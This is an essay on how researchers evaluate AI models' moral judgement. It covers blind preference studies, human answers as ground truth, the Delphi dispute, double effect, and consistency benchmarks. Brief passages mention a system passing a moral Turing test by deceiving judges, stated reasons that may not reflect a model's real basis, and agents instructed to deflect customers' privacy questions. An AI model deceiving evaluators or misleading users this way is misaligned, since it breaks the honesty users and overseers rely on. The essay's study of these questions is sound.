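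The headline overstates the study's findings. Appiah was the only human expert, and the raters reported how the advice seemed to them, which is why the paper's title refers to *perceived* expertise. Appiah also writes for newspaper readers, who may want to be entertained or challenged as well as advised. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are.

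Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, studied how people's agreement with answers to moral scenarios relates to their suspicions about who wrote them. They used answers to 60 of Greene and colleagues' scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, both obsolete by 2026. Each answer contained a yes or no and a short justification. New participants said whether they agreed with both parts and guessed whether a person or a machine had written them, with a small bonus for each correct guess. Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one, text-davinci-003.

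Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, regardless of who had written them. Yet in "personal" dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with people's. They therefore tended to prefer some of the machine's answers while attributing them to humans. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add spelling mistakes, participants found them harder to identify as machine-written, but still agreed less with answers they thought were a machine's.

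Participants decided for themselves which answers were artificial, so their suspicion may have lowered agreement, or they may have suspected a machine because they found an answer cold or wrong. Garcia and colleagues found that people tended to reject justifications based on the number of lives saved, and suggest that people expect such reasoning from a machine. Randomly labelling answers "human" or "AI" would show how much the belief itself affects agreement.

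Participants may also have preferred the newer model's answers in personal dilemmas mainly because of their verdicts rather than their reasoning. The model endorsed the harmful act in these dilemmas less often than the human writers did. If most participants thought the act was wrong, they would agree with the model more often for that reason alone. Comparing only answers with the same verdict would remove this advantage.

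### What a preference shows

A blind preference is good evidence that people will find a model's moral advice acceptable, or even impressive, when they don't know its source. This matters in practice because people may accept harmful guidance uncritically when it reads well, a concern Aharoni and colleagues raise. Blind comparisons are also evidence against the idea that a model's moral explanations are obviously worse than ordinary people's.

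A preference is much weaker evidence that the preferred answer is right, or that the reasoning behind it is sound. Readers can reward fluency, length, a kind tone or a conclusion they already held. They may also miss something an answer has overlooked, because noticing it would require the skill that the test is meant to measure. The result also depends on who wrote the human answers. The same model might beat a hurried student, tie with a careful one and lose to a friend who knows the person asking.

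To reduce some of these problems, Kilov and colleagues suggest having a model rephrase the human answers, or people rephrase the model's, so that both have the same style. It would also help to use different kinds of judges. Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) did this in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, which compared GPT-4 with Appiah's column using people recruited online, business students and an expert panel as judges. A preference that only lay people shared would suggest that style strongly influenced their judgements, though agreement between experts and lay people would not prove that either group was right.

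The raters also need testing. A researcher could damage the reasoning in a good answer without changing its style, for instance by leaving out someone who could be harmed or by basing the conclusion on a fact that isn't in the story. If raters liked the damaged version as much as the original, their preference for a model over an ethicist would be very weak evidence of which one reasons better.

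## Arguments over human judgement as the standard of correctness

It is hard to say what would prove a moral judgement right, but most researchers who test models' moral judgement score it against human answers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts. Only ten considered whether a verdict might be reasonable without matching a particular reference.

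### From what people think to what is right

In the invented case of the flooded street, 72 of 100 people said that Ines may divert the water, but it doesn't follow that she may. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that premises about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. The inference needs another premise, such as "whatever most people call permissible is permissible". Few would accept it, since majorities in many societies have accepted slavery. Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni make a similar objection to ethics benchmarks in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). A benchmark needs correct answers to score against, and they argue that ethics has no such ground truth for a dataset to record. They prefer to speak of "values" rather than "ethics", because researchers then have to say whose values they mean.

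Defenders of a human standard do not need the extra premise. They need only claim that careful judgements are evidence about what is permissible, much as witnesses' reports are evidence about an accident.

Philosophers already use judgements this way. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described the method of reflective equilibrium, in which someone starts with her considered judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises one or the other when they conflict. For example, the principle "save the greater number" fits most people's verdict on the switch case but not on the footbridge case. Someone who shares both verdicts can add an exception for using a person as a means, but then has to check whether she accepts what it implies about Thomson's loop case. Or she can decide that her verdict on the footbridge case was a mistake. Critics of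 majority opinion also rely on moral judgements, such as the judgement that past majorities were wrong about slavery.

This defence, however, covers only some judgements and treats none of them as final. Rawls set aside judgements that people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Researchers who average 25 quick answers from paid participants do little of this screening. Peter Singer has long objected that even careful judgements may be left over from religion or custom, in which case a theory that fits them well only systematises old prejudices.

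Developers can't replace human judgement with answers calculated from the correct moral theory, because philosophers don't agree on which theory is correct. David Bourget and David Chalmers report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023) that deontology (which prioritises duties), consequentialism (outcomes) and virtue ethics (character) each attracted about a third of the philosophers they surveyed. This disagreement makes human judgement harder to replace as the standard of correctness, but it doesn't make human judgement more accurate.

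Wide agreement is a better reason for trust. If 101 judges each independently have a 60% chance of being right about a case, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, by Condorcet's jury theorem. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and counting votes would not reveal which situation we were in. Judges who share an upbringing are also far from independent. Agreement is evidence for a verdict only to the extent that people would have been less likely to agree if the verdict had been wrong. That seems plausible for the verdict that torturing a child for fun is wrong, but less so for the verdict that eating meat is permissible, because most of the judges eat meat and would have to change their habits if they decided otherwise.

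The case for treating human answers as correct is therefore strongest where nearly everyone agrees and has no stake in the answer. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that models already match people well on high-consensus cases, so these cases may do little to distinguish one good model from another. Changing a word can make them harder, as when Schröder and colleagues altered the scenario about wrongfully convicted prisoners.

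The order of the stories also affects people's ratings, which counts against treating the ratings as correct. Reading order doesn't change whether an act is permissible, so if it changes people's answers, some of those answers must be wrong. If a share *a* of those who read about an act first and a share *b* of those who read about it second call it permissible, the average share of wrong answers across the two groups is at least |*a* − *b*|/2, whichever verdict is correct. With shares of 80% and 60%, that minimum is 10%, while the actual figure is 30% if the act is permissible and 70% if it isn't. The majority can still be right despite an order effect of this size. Order effects are a more serious problem when the majority changes sides, or when a researcher treats a half-point difference between two stories as a moral fact that models should reproduce.

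Kilov and colleagues compare predicting moral judgements to predicting people's answers to arithmetic questions. A program that predicted those answers perfectly would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. They also cite experiments in which models scored better than people on ethics datasets but made basic moral errors that people rarely make. The comparison is a good reason not to infer competence from agreement with human judgements. It helps less in choosing another standard, because a teacher can check 8 ÷ ½ without asking anyone's opinion, but there is no equally independent way to check whether Ines may divert the water.

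### The Delphi dispute

Researchers argued over these issues in public after the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online in October 2021. Users typed in an action and received a verdict such as "It's okay" or "It's wrong". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how Delphi was trained on about 1.7 million human moral judgements pooled from several datasets. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) describes the approach as deliberately bottom-up, because the developers encoded no high-level ethical principles and had the system learn from individual situations. Delphi gave some strange verdicts, calling "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*. After criticism, the developers made clear that the website was strictly a research demonstration and changed the software to prevent racist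 and sexist verdicts.

In *A word on machine ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) objected to automating moral judgement at all. Delphi's training data record what some people think, but its answers are phrased as moral verdicts. A user who reads "It's wrong" doesn't learn who thinks so or how many people disagree.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, defend Delphi as a descriptive system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. They base their approach on Rawls, who wanted to work from the judgements of competent people towards general principles. They also point out that millions of people already rely on chatbots when making decisions. Refusing to study what machines learn about morality would not stop people from relying on them.

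Describing people's moral judgements is a legitimate aim, but Delphi's answers did not make that aim clear. The designers could have had Delphi print "Most of our respondents would call this wrong", which anyone can check with a survey. The description becomes a standard of correctness once another program acts on it. Jiang and colleagues also use Delphi as a component of larger AI systems. If such a system blocks whatever Delphi calls wrong, its designers are treating Delphi's predictions as correct, and they need a reason to think that the respondents are right or have the authority to decide.

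The same problem arises with the team's repairs. If the racist verdicts misrepresented what respondents thought, removing them made the description more accurate. Otherwise, removing them was a moral correction, and the team must have taken its standard from somewhere other than the data. Jin and colleagues are explicit about this in their own work, calling the Moral Machine data descriptive and saying that developers must avoid perpetuating human preferences that are harmful, partial or parochial.

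### The claims of people who live with the system

Another argument for following people's judgements doesn't depend on their being right. If software controls a town's flood defences, the residents can reasonably demand that it follow norms they recognise, as they can of officials. Snoswell and colleagues make a related argument, drawing on Rawls's later work. People in a pluralistic society have to cooperate with others whose views they don't share, which is easier if they can predict how those others will respond to moral reasons. A system with correct but incomprehensible verdicts would be hard to cooperate with.

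This argument supports using the residents' judgements as the baseline, rather than the usual judgements of online volunteers in another country. Averaging residents' ratings is also a poor substitute for letting them debate and amend the rules. The majority's claim has limits, however. If most residents wanted the software always to flood the poorest district, the people living there would have at least as strong a claim against it as the majority has for it.

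### Does intention bear on permissibility?

People's permissibility ratings tend to fall as their intention ratings rise, but philosophers disagree about whether an agent's intentions affect what the agent may do, and even reliable ratings from the right people would not settle that. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. A believer in double effect would have to answer that he may if he aims to destroy the factory and only foresees the children's deaths, but not if he aims to kill the children to terrorise the enemy, even if the bombs and the damage would be the same. Thomson found this answer absurd, because she thought the pilot should be considering the factory and the hospital rather than examining his own mind.

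Scanlon develops the argument in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it to criticise how someone decided, and holds that intention matters mainly for criticism. Intention can seem to matter for permissibility because it helps predict what an agent will do. For example, a pilot who wants the children dead might come back if the first bombs miss them.

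Defenders of double effect can reply that the pilot doesn't have to examine his mind, because he is choosing between plans, and a plan that depends on children dying differs from one that doesn't, even if both begin with the same bombs. William FitzPatrick concedes more in *Acts, Intentions, and Moral Permissibility* (2003), where he holds, roughly, that an act is permissible if it has a justification that doesn't involve intending the harm, whatever the agent's real motive. On this view, the vengeful pilot may drop the bombs, although wanting the children dead reflects badly on him. The shove on the footbridge remains impermissible because nobody can save the five that way without using the man's body.

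These views give different verdicts if a bystander throws the switch only because he hates the workman on the side track:

| | The shove compared with the switch | Throwing the switch out of hatred |
|---|---|---|
| Double effect as usually stated | Worse, because the agent intends the harm | Impermissible |
| FitzPatrick's version | Worse, because no acceptable plan includes it | Permissible |
| Thomson and Scanlon | Worse only if something besides intention differs, such as the man's rights | Permissible |

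MoCa and OffTheRails make the first comparison, between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. All three views allow a difference there, so a model that matches people's judgements on it could be following any of them. To distinguish the first view from the other two, researchers would have to change the agent's motive while keeping the act and its effects the same.

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, people who rate the hateful bystander's act as less permissible are either making a mistake or judging his character instead of his act. The link between their permissibility and intention ratings would then help predict people's answers, but developers would have no reason to train it into a model that gives advice. A correlation across different stories could still be legitimate, because using someone's body makes the harm intended and may also violate that person's rights. Intention judgements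 remain useful on every view, since Thomson and Scanlon don't deny that a bad intention can justify criticising the agent.

### Imitation, performance and competence

*Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, 2000) proposed a moral Turing test, which seems to avoid the need for correct answers, and discussed its weaknesses. Judges might identify the machine, and so fail it, because it behaved better than people do. A test based on conversation also emphasises the ability to explain one's reasons, which matters more in some moral theories than in others. Their comparative version, which requires the machine only to seem no less moral than a person, removes the first problem, but this standard may be too low, since we might want machines to avoid failings that we tolerate in one another.

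Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz reject imitation entirely in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). They argue that a system could pass by deceiving the judges, by reasoning inadequately or by behaving less well than it can. They propose verification instead, in which designers build transparent reasoning processes that reliably determine what the system does. This demand is reasonable for a robot with explicit rules but hard for a language model to meet, because its written reasons may not describe what caused its answer.

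Researchers can still look for evidence in how a model's answers change. Julia Haas and colleagues propose a way to do this in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the university where one of the paper's authors works, describes several obstacles to testing competence:

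- Models may have memorised standard moral questions and the commentary on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the paper's name for the resulting uncertainty, the "facsimile problem". Haas and colleagues recommend unfamiliar questions designed to defeat guessing.
- Many details affect a moral judgement and many others don't. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A test should vary both kinds of detail.
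- Answers can change, or even reverse, when a question switches from multiple choice to a short open response, so researchers need to repeat each scenario in several formats.
- Morality varies between cultures. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this, and suggest a global effort to develop culturally specific evaluations.

Haas and colleagues argue that competence matters even when a model's answers are good, because it is likely to be the best evidence that the model will perform reliably at scale. A model that condemns lies only because the word "lie" appears will do well until someone describes a lie without using the word. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* makes the more optimistic claim that a good current model will almost always give a more sophisticated and sensible answer to a moral problem than most people would. This is an informal impression,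 but it has some force, because consistently good answers to varied and unfamiliar problems would be hard to explain if the model responded to nothing morally relevant.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that current models lack "competence" if the word implies motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues' tests use the word in a more modest sense, checking whether answers depend on the right considerations. People would fail some of these tests too, because the order of the stories affects their judgements.

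### Filtered judgements and expert panels

An alternative to averaging all judgements is to keep only those that pass some filter. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's data, the push was rated on the bad side of the scale's midpoint in either order, while throwing the switch moved from the good side to the bad side depending on the order. A filter that removed such unstable verdicts would keep the push but discard the switch, one of the most studied cases in the field. The remaining verdicts would be more trustworthy, but the filter would tend to remove the cases on which people most want guidance. Asking people to think carefully is not a reliable filter, since it didn't reduce the order effect.

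Expert panels have similar problems. The order in which cases are presented affects philosophers' judgements too, and Kilov and colleagues' assessors didn't prefer philosophers' answers to lay people's. Philosophers also disagree with each other. In Bourget and Chalmers' survey, 63% favoured throwing the switch and 13% opposed it, while 22% favoured the shove and 56% opposed it. A panel can usefully report such a split, but if it has to produce a single verdict, that verdict will depend partly on who its members are.

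Snoswell and colleagues recommend against requiring a single correct verdict in most cases. They would instead assess whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it can justify them adequately, whether it is consistent across morally similar situations and whether its mistakes are reasonable. This approach also relies on human judgement, because someone has to decide what range is acceptable, but only to rule out clearly unreasonable views, on which people are more likely to agree. Justifications are harder to assess, and none of the 69 papers in their survey investigated whether a model's stated reasons were the real basis of its verdicts.

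### Consistency tests

Researchers can test some kinds of consistency without collecting human answers. Katelyn Wasson and colleagues tested transitivity in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. If a model judges A morally worse than B, and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. If it doesn't, its choices can't come from a ranking of the acts by how wrong they are. The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions, each of a violation of one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care, and recorded the probability that the model would choose each description as the worse one. Each set of choices covered all 21 pairs of principles, and testing the five models at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders produced 60 sets.

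In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. This is much better than chance. If a coin toss decided each pair, the probability that all 21 choices would form a ranking is 7!/2²¹, or about 0.24%. But the rankings were weak and unstable:

- Only eight sets fitted a ranking when every choice had to have a probability of at least 0.9. Six of the eight came from GPT-5.2.
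- Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of them, Grok's ranking of physical harm fell from worst of the seven to second least bad.
- Averaging over severity and order hid these problems. Four of the five models then had similar, orderly rankings, with physical harm first and disloyalty last.

The models answered without reasoning first, so models that deliberate might do better. Wasson and colleagues also stress that transitivity is necessary but not sufficient for this competence. For example, a program that always chose the first description would produce a perfectly transitive ranking if the pairs always listed the principles in the same order, and only reversing the pairs would reveal the flaw. A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, deny that "worse than" is always transitive.

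*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models as agents in three simulated workplaces. In one, a customer of a financial service asks what the company does with their data, and the agent's instructions encourage it to link to the privacy policy instead of answering directly. The tests measure four properties of a model's decisions. The decisions should stay the same when only the wording changes, shift in one direction or not at all as the stakes rise, and not be close to random. When everyone affected prefers one option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model should choose that option.

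No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Rewording a scenario changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one scenario. The scores don't depend on which policy a model follows. In the privacy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the information and Kimi K2.6 withheld it 85–90% of the time, but their overall scores were nearly the same (0.81 and 0.80 out of 1).

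This neutrality has a cost. A model that answered questions about medical records as readily as questions about email addresses, and changed course only when everyone agreed that it should, would get a perfect score. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the score could encourage rigid rule-following, and advise against using it as a training reward until someone has tested this. The penalty for randomness also conflicts with the aim of representing disagreement. If a model takes an action with probability *p* regardless of the stakes, its score for decisiveness is

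1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*).

A model that reproduced human opinion about Ines by approving 72% of the time would score only 0.19.

Consistency tests also depend on moral judgement, because someone has to decide which changes should make no difference. Changes to a story's wording are a fairly easy case. It is harder to decide whether pushing a man off a bridge by hand differs morally from dropping him with a lever, and people rated those acts more than a point apart. A researcher who requires the same answer to both has already decided that people are wrong to rate them differently.

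### Testing whether a model applies a norm correctly

A model can be perfectly consistent and still reason badly. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, propose testing whether models can apply moral principles, and distinguish two tasks. In the first, the model predicts

P(*j* | *q*, *π*),

the distribution of judgements *j* that a population *π* would give in answer to a question *q*. In the second, the model receives a moral theory *T* and has to give a judgement with a justification that validly derives it from *T* and the relevant facts. The tasks are independent, because a model can predict a population's answers without being able to justify any of them, and can apply a theory correctly when the population rejects it.

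The doctrine of double effect suits the second task because its conditions are explicit. If diverting water is morally indifferent in itself, Ines's action meets all four conditions. She aims to save the five, the man's drowning does nothing to save them, and saving five lives is a serious enough reason. A model could apply the doctrine correctly even if its own verdict is that her action is impermissible. The researcher could then change the story so that the man's body blocks a drain and keeps the water away from the five. A model that understood the doctrine would recognise that the third condition now fails.

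*MoReBench* includes 150 examples that test reasoning under five ethical frameworks, and its results suggest that models favour some of them, such as Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. Such a test requires experts to agree about what each theory implies, though people can still disagree about what Ines should do. Kierans and colleagues report that no shared dataset records these implications, so each group of researchers has to write its own version of each theory.

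Better datasets may not be able to settle some disagreements. The problem of closeness, for instance, leaves even defenders of double effect unsure how to show that Foot's cavers intend the fat man's death. Applying theories correctly also doesn't determine which one to use. A model that applied both utilitarianism and double effect perfectly would approve of the shove under utilitarianism and reject it under double effect, and its users would still have to decide which verdict to follow.
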